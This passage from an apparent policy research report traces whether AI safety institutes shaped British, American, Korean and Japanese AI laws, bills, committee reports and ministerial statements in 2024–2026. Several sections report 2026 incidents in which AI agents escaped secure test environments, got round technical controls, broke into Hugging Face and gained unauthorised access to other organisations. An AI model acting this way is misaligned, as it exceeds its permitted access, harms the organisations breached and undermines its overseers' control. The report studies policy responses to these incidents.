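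A newer policy would be better evidence if it contained a less common part of the guidance, such as the rule that a substitute task should be at least as easy as the real crime. The company might still have reached that rule independently, so a footnote citing the guidance or a statement from its staff would help a great deal. A missing footnote would prove little, because the draft is voluntary and gives a company no reason to announce that it complied.

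State laws that refer to national standards are even weaker evidence. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they take such standards into account. NIST's misuse guidance may not count as a standard because it is an unfinished draft, and a company could meet the requirement by describing its use of NIST's older, finished AI Risk Management Framework instead.

Federal agencies have assigned work to the centre. NIST announced that CAISI had signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through the USAi platform. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) also listed among the centre's tasks publishing guidelines that would let agencies run their own evaluations. The agreement and the guidelines could both lead agencies to use the methods in AI 800-1, though the newer AI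 800-2 is a more likely source.

In October 2026 a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance for developers of the most capable models. It covers independent testing and stronger controls on the closed environments in which developers test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). 800-1 also covers independent testing, but by late 2026 this recommendation was so common that the overlap doesn't show that 800-1 influenced the guidance.

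A search of federal documents for "dual-use foundation models" or "AI Safety Institute" could also miss later uses of the same method, because the vocabulary has changed. Within weeks of the September order, for instance, NASA was rewriting its communications and digital systems to replace "AI", according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026).

The centre has made one claim about the influence of its newer guidance abroad. It hosted members of the international network of institutes in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST wrote afterwards that the group's preliminary consensus on automated evaluations "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft on benchmarks. As the host, the centre is not a neutral judge of its own influence on the meeting. The draft was still open for comment afterwards, so the network could also have influenced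 the draft.

The EU code's rule on elicitation is the strongest candidate for foreign use of 800-1 itself. In July 2024, US AISI advised developers to account for any gap between their testers' effort and what an attacker could apply. Around the turn of the year, the code's drafters added a requirement that companies match what misusers could realistically do. Markus Anderljung, one of the nine people who wrote the code's safety chapter, had also signed comments on NIST's first draft from GovAI, an Oxford nonprofit (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*), so at least one of the nine knew the American text well.

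That is a more direct link to a specific institute document than any in the record for UK AISI. It still falls just short of a traceable match because the idea wasn't distinctive enough. METR had already written about the gap between testers' and attackers' efforts, and Anderljung and his colleagues at GovAI worked on the same questions. They could have brought the idea to Brussels even if NIST had never published a draft.

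## Reading national and state AI laws for institute findings

Few outsiders can be shown to have used NIST's misuse guidance, but members of Congress have been keen to give the centre that wrote it a permanent place in law. The British government promised UK AISI a similar place in law in 2024. Clauses like these assign an institute a role, and legislators can write them without having read any of its results.

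If an institute reported that a model had broken into a simulated company network without help, a law that used the finding might require extra security for any model that can do the same. Readers looking for institute findings in a law should therefore focus less on the clause that names the institute than on the duties, the thresholds, any opening statement of facts, and the hearings and notes that accompanied the bill.

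### Britain's promise to put the institute into law

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new Labour government announced that it would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In a statement published by UK Parliament, a minister added that the legislation would put the AI Safety Institute "on a statutory footing" with "a permanent remit". UK AISI is a unit inside a government department, so ministers can close or redirect it without asking Parliament. An Act establishes a statutory body and sets out its functions, so closing the body or changing its functions usually takes new legislation.

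UK AISI was about eight months old at the time, and the case for the bill had little to do with its results. In its September 2024 paper on the planned bill, the Tony Blair Institute relayed press reports that the science department wanted to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body. The Tony Blair Institute judged that existing models posed limited risks to national security. It mainly argued that nobody knew what later models would do and that the government lacked the tools to find out. It cited the interim International AI Safety Report, but only for the general point that AI could worsen cyber and biological threats. On this argument, Parliament would give UK AISI a legal role so that it could produce findings the government didn't yet have.

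The government repeated the promise twice in January 2025. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reported in its summary, *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, that ministers would consult on legislation and intended to make the institute a statutory body. Later that week, SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) described a reply to a Commons committee in which the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to publish the consultation "shortly". According to the reply, the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers.

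According to a Guardian story relayed in TipRanks' *U.K. delays proposals to regulate AI, Guardian reports*, ministers had originally planned something rather different, a short bill within months of taking office that would require companies to hand over their models for the institute to test. A "statutory" institute might still test only by agreement, which is very different from having the power to demand a model, so anyone citing the British promise as evidence of the institute's standing needs to say which version they mean. By the time of the Guardian story, the government had delayed the bill until 2026 and expected it to cover copyright as well as safety.

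Ministers kept saying that an AI bill was coming. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle in July 2024 and Lord Vallance, the science minister, a year later, both using the phrase "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". The identical wording suggests that Vallance was repeating a departmental line rather than expressing new thinking about the bill. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reports that the new science secretary, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no AI bill. Ministers hoped to address some of the harms through the Online Safety Act and an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill.

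The consultation did not appear either. On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain needed an AI law covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked when the consultation would begin, almost seventeen months after the government had promised to launch it shortly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

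Lord Harper, a Conservative, then pressed the minister, Baroness Lloyd, for an explanation. She repeated that the government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use, because existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. She cited no institute findings for or against a bill. Earlier in her speech she had said that Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because of the institute's findings. If she was right, the institute was changing companies' products while its promised law was lapsing. However, her claim comes from the institute's own government, and she didn't name the findings or the safeguards.

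Some peers used the institute's record to argue against legislation. Lord Young of Acton pointed out that Anthropic had sent its Mythos model to the institute for evaluation, and took this as a sign that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. If legislators accept that argument, successful voluntary tests weaken the case for making testing compulsory. An institute could therefore influence the law by making a bill seem unnecessary, and a search of statutes would not reveal that influence.

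Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, wanted to keep half of the original promise. He had proposed a private member's bill to make UK AISI an independent statutory body that would test advanced models before and after release and advise both government and Parliament. He pointed out that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing. But his main reason was that a future government hostile to AI regulation could close the institute "overnight", an argument that does not depend on the institute's findings. The bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which members' bills get time for debate.

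A 2024 Tony Blair Institute paper had warned about this. It said the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British advisory body, was less effective because it never became independent as planned. UK AISI was also meant to become independent and so far has not been made so by law, though it has had much more money and attention.

### The British position now

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 reopened the question of whether to make testing compulsory. In August, eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Britain had not ruled it out after AI agents crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider requiring tests before deployment if existing mechanisms failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*.

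Ministers have made no firmer commitment since. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined in September to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Narayan (2026) wrote to a committee chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

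Narayan also made a historical argument for institutes in the speech. He said early laws protecting children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He then praised UK AISI's experts as part of the state's modern capability. The comparison only partly holds, because the institute has expertise but, unlike the inspectors, no laws to enforce. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the institute's lack of statutory access to models as a gap.

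On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles for an international agreement on AI, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. When a committee asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) found no timetable for a bill.

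There is good evidence that the institute affected this announcement. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister quoted a letter from the institute and named it as one source of his intervention, along with conversations with AI companies and other leaders. This attributed use of the institute's advice appears in a policy statement, not in any bill.

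The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the one relevant bill that the government is determined to pass, leaves little room for institute findings. It tightens rules for essential services and data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that it covers all hazards "instead of specifying particular risks of technologies", so that it won't go out of date. That approach would require drafters to leave out a specific result about AI even if the result had prompted the bill. Evidence of institute influence is more likely to appear in the guidance under the bill, or in the review of government services that ministers have promised to add to the bill.

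### Bills to write the American centre into law

The most developed American proposal is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for it on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. For 2026, Congress appropriated at most $10 million.

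Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient", arguing that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the money. Roll Call reported that he proposed $100 million a year and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The reported exchange was about workload and budgets, not about an evaluation that had exposed a danger and shown the need for more testing.

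The committee approved other bills that day that overlap with NIST's guidance on misuse. One would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, and another would start a pilot to develop resources for documenting models. The guidance had recommended protecting researchers who report flaws and publishing transparency reports. But tracking flaws and documenting models are common ideas in computer security and machine learning, so the overlap doesn't show that the guidance influenced the bills.

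In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S 3952, which would also put the centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, co-sponsored it. Her later framework goes much further. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as a six-point plan, released on 7 October without legislative text. Under the plan, NIST would set standards for the most capable models, including open-source ones. Government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied.

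If Congress turned that plan into law, NIST's technical documents could become the basis of legal duties, and which methods they recommend would matter a great deal. But that influence would be in the future and would come from the assigned role. The reported framework cites no test result by CAISI or UK AISI. It does include one distinctive item, the risk of AI agents "escaping secure testing environments". An institute might well have warned about this, but companies had already disclosed several real escapes by October, so the item may have come from those disclosures instead.

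The other main proposals regulate developers directly. On 4 June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would put the American centre into law, override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the provision on the centre as part of an effort to codify existing programmes.

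The draft's key numbers have a documented source in California's SB 53, not in an institute's work. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold, harm thresholds and opening phrase. Trahan's office also published a document saying that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Because the shared details are distinctive and the sponsors named the state laws, the match with California's statute is at least traceable.

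Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan and four other original co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill sets tiers of duties by developer size, including model cards, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors wanted national rules to replace a patchwork of state ones. Unlike the June draft, the bill ties coverage to a company's investment in AI research and development, so a future bill that used this test would probably have taken it from the FRONTIER Act.

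Statements about foreign law need checking too. In the Lords debate of 4 June, Baroness Alexander said that the Trump administration had just issued an order "compelling" developers to submit new models for review, and asked whether Britain would follow. Roll Call and another peer later in the debate both described the reviews as voluntary. If Britain ever adopts compulsory testing and credits the American example, the credit may be mistaken.

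### What moved members of Congress

By September 2026 senators were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Institute evaluations might have inspired the proposal, because an official could hardly block a model without testing it.

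LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources close to talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune gave a different reason for the senators' bill. They said the resignation of an Anthropic researcher had largely motivated it. The anonymous sources may have their own reasons for saying this, but they had no obvious reason to hide a government evaluation if one had been important.

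Advocates outside Congress cited similar events on 16 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They based their case on the summer's incidents involving AI agents and on whistleblowers' accounts. In November, the members of a new House caucus on AI safety also pointed to incidents. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes their statement about an OpenAI agent that escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also cited Anthropic's warning that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

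Anyone writing about AI in the second half of 2026 could have drawn on these incidents. An institute and a senator may both have begun to worry about escaping agents because they read the same company disclosure in July. So if an institute report from August and a bill from September both discuss escaping agents, that is weak evidence that the report influenced the bill. Better evidence would be a detail in the bill that only testing could have revealed, such as how often agents escaped under particular conditions, or which safeguard stopped them.

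An institute could have affected the debate indirectly by helping members understand incidents that companies had disclosed. The House caucus plans to invite government officials, developers and outside experts to brief its members. Records of those briefings would be worth comparing with any bill its members write.

None of the federal proposals had become law by late November 2026. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while leading companies signed a voluntary accord with the President. The codification bill has bipartisan support, but a committee vote is an early stage, and the text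 may still change.

### State laws and a number older than the institutes

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It gives no institute a role by name, and it refers to national standards but lets the company choose the document. The law also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules, and a developer can then follow the federal version. This provision could lead to state use of the American centre's work, but it isn't itself an example of such use. If the office designated a document written by the centre, that would be a clear case, with a date and a public record.

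Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Hochul and legislators agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53, so if both laws contain a sentence that resembles an institute report, New York's version most likely came from SB 53.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a measure of the total arithmetic done in training. South Korea's government later used the same figure in the decree that carries out its AI law. Because the figure looks technical and appears in three jurisdictions, a reader might conclude that the institutes' network had agreed on it and spread it.

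On 30 October 2023, days before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations as an interim threshold for reporting to the government. The claim that an institute invented the number therefore fails a hoop test. California's vetoed SB 1047 also used it in 2024. An institute may have advised someone to keep the number, but the drafters could have taken it from the order or the bill.

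### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, names the body most directly. Article 12 says that the science minister "may" operate an AI safety research institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. The British government promised UK AISI this role, although the Korean law permits an institute without guaranteeing one.

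The Korean institute opened in late November 2024 and the National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December, so the institute's findings almost certainly didn't shape it. A month is too short to test models, publish results and change a bill that legislators had been discussing for years. The British or American institutes' work could have influenced the Act, since both had been running for about a year, but Article 12 more likely reflects the government's earlier decision to create a Korean institute.

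The rules issued later under the Act are a better place to look for the institute's findings. The Act requires developers of the most computationally intensive systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and leaves the details to the government. Ministry notices could therefore adopt the institute's evaluation methods without changing the Act. If a dated institute report were followed by a notice with the same unusual test, the two would be worth comparing closely.

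The Diet passed Japan's AI Promotion Act in May 2025, more than a year after Japan's institute opened, so the institute could have influenced it. But the Act does not name the institute. It creates an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, provides for a basic plan and guidelines to be prepared by the government, and sets no fines for developers. Its duties are so general that there is no obvious place in them for an institute's findings. Any effect of the institute is more likely to appear in guidelines and purchasing rules.

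### The laws side by side

In the table, a grade of "none" means that the public record doesn't contain even a claim of influence, which is the lowest grade. For the American proposals, the findings column covers the sponsors' reported explanations and summaries. Those entries could change in light of hearing transcripts or the committee report that normally accompanies a bill to the House floor.

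| Law or proposal | Assigned role | Institute finding cited | Grade for use of findings | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI bill, promised in 2024 | Statutory footing for UK AISI; compulsory testing in one reported version | None in the ministerial promises | None | No; the government never introduced it |
| Lord Tarassenko's bill | Independent statutory body to test models and advise Parliament | None; he cited access to Mythos and the risk of closure | None | No; not drawn in the ballot |
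| House bill to codify CAISI | Legal status, new name, $20 million a year authorised | None reported | None | No; through committee in June 2026 |
| S 3952 | Legal status; voluntary testing standards | None reported | None | No |
| Great American AI Act | Legal status for CAISI | None reported; key thresholds match SB 53 | None | No; discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | None reported | None reported | None | No; introduced in July 2026 |
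| Cantwell framework | NIST sets standards; government and outside groups test | None reported | Resemblance, on escaping agents | No; no bill text |
| California's SB 53 | None by name; refers to national standards and federal guidance | None | Traceable match with the International AI Safety Report, but with no institute's own finding | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None by name | None | None | From January 2027 |
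| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Minister may run a safety research institute | None | None | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None by name | None | None | Yes, since 2025 |

The second column is much fuller than the fourth, where only one entry is stronger than a resemblance. That entry concerns a report that UK AISI helped to produce, not the institute's own testing.

### Is a place in the statute book a sign of influence?

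Supporters of the institutes can reasonably argue that legislators don't give money, duties and legal protection to bodies whose work they consider useless. Members of the House committee knew the American centre's record. They could have closed the centre, left it alone or given its work to another agency, but they voted unanimously to keep it and to authorise at least twice as much a year as Congress had appropriated for 2026. Lord Harper, who opposes a single AI regulator, called the British institute "very successful". The institutes' years of evaluations probably had some influence on this support.

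The institute's findings probably did influence the decision to give it a role, but its reputation is enough to explain that decision. A legislator can know that an institute employs good engineers and gets early access to models without knowing what any of its tests found. The Prime Minister's praise, a minister's speech and Anthropic's decision to share a model would all support that impression. The clause that assigns the role doesn't show whether the institute changed how legislators think about AI, which Weiss calls conceptual use, or whether they are only using its good name.

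The House committee also voted 29–0 that day to put the National AI Research Resource into law. That programme gives academics computing power, data and tools, and doesn't exist to test models for danger, so members evidently didn't need findings about AI risk to want a programme made permanent. They may have wanted to protect a useful service, support research in their districts or settle an uncertain budget, and any of those motives could apply to CAISI.

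Suppose, using invented numbers, that legislators who had relied on the centre's findings would vote to codify it 60% of the time, and those who had never read any would do so 50% of the time because they liked the idea of such a centre. A vote to codify would then be 1.2 times as likely if the findings had mattered. A reader who initially saw a 30% chance that the findings had mattered would raise it to about 34%. Someone who believes that legislators who hadn't read the findings would rarely support a centre should replace the 50% with a lower figure and would raise their estimate further, but the unanimous vote for the research resource makes a lower figure hard to defend.

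Whether an institute has a role in law is poor evidence of whether it has influence. UK AISI still has no statute, yet the Prime Minister quoted its letter when he announced a new policy on AI. South Korea's institute gained its place in law within weeks of opening, before it could have produced much for anyone to use.

A role can still lead to influence later, and some clauses make this more likely than others. A clause that provides only money keeps an institute running. A duty to advise Parliament, as Lord Tarassenko proposed, would create a public record that members could cite. A power to demand models would produce results that companies might otherwise keep private. Cantwell's plan would go furthest, because developers would have to meet standards that NIST wrote. For each clause, an investigator should note when it takes effect and look for findings in the regulations, notices and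 amendments that follow.

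## Testimony, letters and briefings to ministers

UK and US legislators have been more willing to give institutes a place in law than to use their findings in legislation. Findings can also reach decision-makers when institute staff testify at committee hearings, write to ministers or brief officials in private. Hearings leave numbered transcripts and letters are dated, so an investigator can trace some of this advice more closely than anything in a statute, but private briefings usually leave no public record.

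### From the hearing to the government's reply

Parliamentary staff number each question in a committee hearing, and the numbering often continues across an inquiry's sessions. The committee's report cites answers by these numbers in its footnotes. The government then replies to the recommendations, usually within two months. An investigator can start from a recommendation, look up the question cited in its footnote, see who answered it, and check what the government did about the recommendation.

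News reports sometimes link testimony to a committee's recommendation when the committee itself may not have done so. On 12 September 2023, Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, was one of four witnesses at the first session of a House of Lords inquiry. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) lists the session as questions 1 to 11. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports his concern that private companies were defining the frontier of the technology, which could create a conflict of interest. "As such", the article continues, the committee recommended safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" in the science department and the regulators.

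The words "as such" are the journalist's. The other witnesses that day came from the Alan Turing Institute, Cambridge University and the company Stability AI, and the committee could have heard the same worry from any of them or in a later session. A footnote to that recommendation citing one of the eleven questions would be much better evidence. Even then, the credit would go to Hogarth for an opinion he held before the institute opened, rather than to the institute for a finding.

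A favourable reply from ministers can also leave the law unchanged. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, describes a report that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published before the 2024 election. The committee wrote that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, and it asked the next government to identify any company that had refused. In its reply in January 2025, the government largely agreed with the committee and promised AI legislation, but it has still not kept that promise.

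### The business committee questions the institute

The best-documented British case from 2026 involves the Commons Business and Trade Committee. In July its members asked to meet UK AISI. On 7 September the committee's chair complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the meeting had not been confirmed after almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute had finally offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce, and wanted an answer by 15 September.

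Because of this delay, the committee put much of its thinking on record before it questioned the institute in public. On 8 July it heard from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who said that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. According to eWEEK, he also told members that UK AISI already had access to recent models before release, so the committee first heard about this access from a minister who had a policy to defend.

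The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published on 22 September, listed possible questions. Members wanted to know whether the law should require safety testing before release, whether companies could decide for themselves if a model needed independent testing, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. All three subjects became headings in the committee's report two months later.

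De Zoete finally testified on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists eleven witnesses in three panels:

- at 2pm, Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, who all work outside the large AI companies;
- at 3pm, policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta;
- at 4pm, de Zoete and two senior civil servants, one from the Cabinet Office and one from the business department.

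The institute supplied one witness in eleven, though Irving had been its chief scientist before he co-founded the company Resolution. A count by current employer would credit none of his evidence to the institute, but crediting all of it would also be wrong because he had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind too.

De Zoete had less freedom to recommend policy than the people on the first panel. Under long-standing guidance, British civil servants who appear before a committee speak for their ministers and don't offer personal views on policy. As director, he could describe what the institute tests and how companies cooperate, but he was poorly placed to recommend that Parliament give the institute new powers.

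The day before the hearing, Narayan announced further measures, including a specialist team to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). De Zoete's answers can't have prompted these measures, but the upcoming hearing may have affected their timing.

### What *Guardrails for growth* took from whom

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November and published it on 18 November as House of Commons paper HC 689. The report lists ten gaps in the British framework. The committee could have drawn nearly all of them from other sources available before de Zoete spoke.

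In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator able to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. On the day of Byrne's letter to de Zoete, Narayan told Parliament about AI agents that had broken out of test environments (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

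| Gap listed in HC 689 | Possible source from before de Zoete's evidence |
|---|---|
| I. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | The 2024 Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set thresholds |
| II. No statutory power to get access to models | The science committee's earlier report (Rowe); the Ada Lovelace Institute (MLex) |
| III. No independent verification of safety claims | The committee's own published questions |
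| IV. Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | The summer's incidents (Narayan) |
| V. No safety evidence required before release | The committee's own published questions |
| VI. No compulsory incident reporting | The committee's own published questions |
| VII. No power to restrict or halt deployment | The Ada Lovelace Institute (MLex) |
| VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No single document, but it is common knowledge that nobody can recall published model weights |
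| IX. Weak liability and redress | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
| X. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Former company employees, who testified two hours earlier |

The table doesn't rule out that the institute had an effect. De Zoete may have persuaded members that a gap was more serious than they thought, or explained how a remedy would work. But the list of gaps would probably have been much the same without him. A better place to look for his influence is the details of the recommendations, such as how early a company should hand over a model or what kind of access testers need.

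The footnotes are a more direct test. The report's first three paragraphs, which set out the benefits and dangers of AI, have six.

| Footnote | Claim it supports | Source | From UK AISI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI could bring Britain significant benefits | Questions 195–199, with no hearing named | Probably not |
| 2 | Estimates of productivity growth | A government assessment and an OECD paper | No |
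| 3 | The same gains in pounds | The committee's own calculation | No |
| 4 | Britain could export its skill in testing AI | A hearing on 14 April 2026 | No |
| 5 | AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks | Questions 6–7, 13, 16 and 23, with no hearing named | Probably not |
| 6 | Rogue actors are interested in AI | A speech by the head of MI5 on 13 October | No |

The two doubtful entries show why question numbers need checking. Footnote 1 more likely refers to the July hearing with ministers than to the October hearing. The July transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), begins at question 195, and its first five questions are about how AI could make Britain richer. In the October hearing, question 195 would come near the end, when de Zoete was giving evidence. But members asked 43 questions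 at the July session, and at that rate the three October panels would have got through only about 130.

The numbers in footnote 5 probably refer to the first panel in October, because they are low and the footnote, unlike footnote 4, doesn't name the earlier inquiry. If so, the committee based its central claim about risk on testimony from people outside government, although the British government runs an institute to measure that risk.

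None of the six footnotes appears to rest on the institute's evidence. They cover only the opening, where a committee tends to cite general material, so the count is weak evidence about the recommendations. Anyone extending the count through the chapter on the ten gaps would need to separate evidence given by the institute from evidence about it. Members also asked the companies how they work with UK AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), so a footnote on the institute's access to models could easily cite an executive from Anthropic or Meta.

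The institute's existence affected the report most clearly in what the committee wrote about the institute's lack of powers. Members warned about the limits of voluntary cooperation and wrote that the government must decide what risk is acceptable and be accountable to Parliament for those decisions. This argument concerns the institute's legal position, and a member could accept it without having read any evaluations.

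It had other support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, published the day before the report, praised the institute but warned that its access to unreleased models had been under threat. At the July hearing, Byrne had said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. A British power to demand models might not solve that problem because, as the committee pointed out, American and Chinese firms beyond British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Supporters of a statutory power could answer that those firms still want British customers.

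The government's reply is due around 18 January 2027. If ministers accept a recommendation, the investigator can use its footnote to trace it to the witness. Ministers might instead reject a recommendation on the grounds that the institute already tests models, which would also be a use of the institute's work.

### The five-month doubling in HCWS314

Unlike the opening of HC 689, Narayan's statement of 7 September (HCWS314) cites a specific finding and names the institute that produced it. He told the House that UK AISI testing, published in May, had found that the length of cyber tasks advanced models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were substantially ahead of that trend. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it.

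If the length of task that models can manage doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/5), or about 5.3, in a year. A model that could manage a one-hour task would be followed a year later by one that could manage a task of more than five hours. This figure is useful to a minister deciding how soon to strengthen cyber defences, and it is more specific than a general remark that AI is improving quickly. The statement is an attributed use of the finding.

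The finding supports the first step of Narayan's argument, that capabilities are growing fast. He then described the summer's incidents, in which agents got round technical controls, reached systems they were not supposed to and, in one case, coordinated with hundreds of other agents over several days. He concluded from these incidents that control techniques have to keep up with capabilities, and then listed what the government was doing.

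| Measure in the statement | Connection with the five-month finding |
|---|---|
| £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents | The government had already committed the money in its Defence Investment Plan |
| Advice on deploying AI agents securely | The National Cyber Security Centre had published it in August |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Already government policy |
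| A possible change to cyber security rules and guidance to cover autonomous AI | Narayan credited "the lessons from these incidents" |
| Tighter security for UK AISI's own tests | The institute's own incident |

The finding helped Narayan justify a set of policies, most of which existed before his statement. It might have influenced some of them earlier, since UK AISI published it in May and had presumably shown it to officials before that. But Narayan did not credit any policy to it, and he could have listed them all without the doubling figure, though it was his best number.

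Chi Onwurah's letter to Narayan of 4 September, the Friday before the statement, may also have prompted it (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what the government made of the July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, whether reporting requirements were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. But the statement covered several departments' programmes and was probably in preparation before that Friday, so her letter may only have confirmed that Parliament was impatient. Narayan's statement discussed the incidents at length but did not address reporting requirements, which reappeared in November as gap VI in HC 689.

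UK AISI also influenced this episode through an incident of its own, in a test that gave agents internet access by design. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan listed the institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a source of the reported cases. If a later rule on containing AI agents mentions UK AISI, an investigator will have to work out whether the drafters were using its research or reacting to its incident.

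Narayan said the government would consider clarifying protections through its Cyber Assessment Framework, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, or technical guidance, and that UK AISI would supply "evidence and technical expertise". This is the most promising part of the statement for tracing influence because it identifies a route for the institute's input before the text exists, which is rare. If a later code contains a distinctive test from the institute's publications, researchers could link it to this announced role.

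### The letter of 29 November

The strongest case of attributed use in Britain concerns a letter, signed by De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, used the letter when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees.

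| Date in 2026 | Event |
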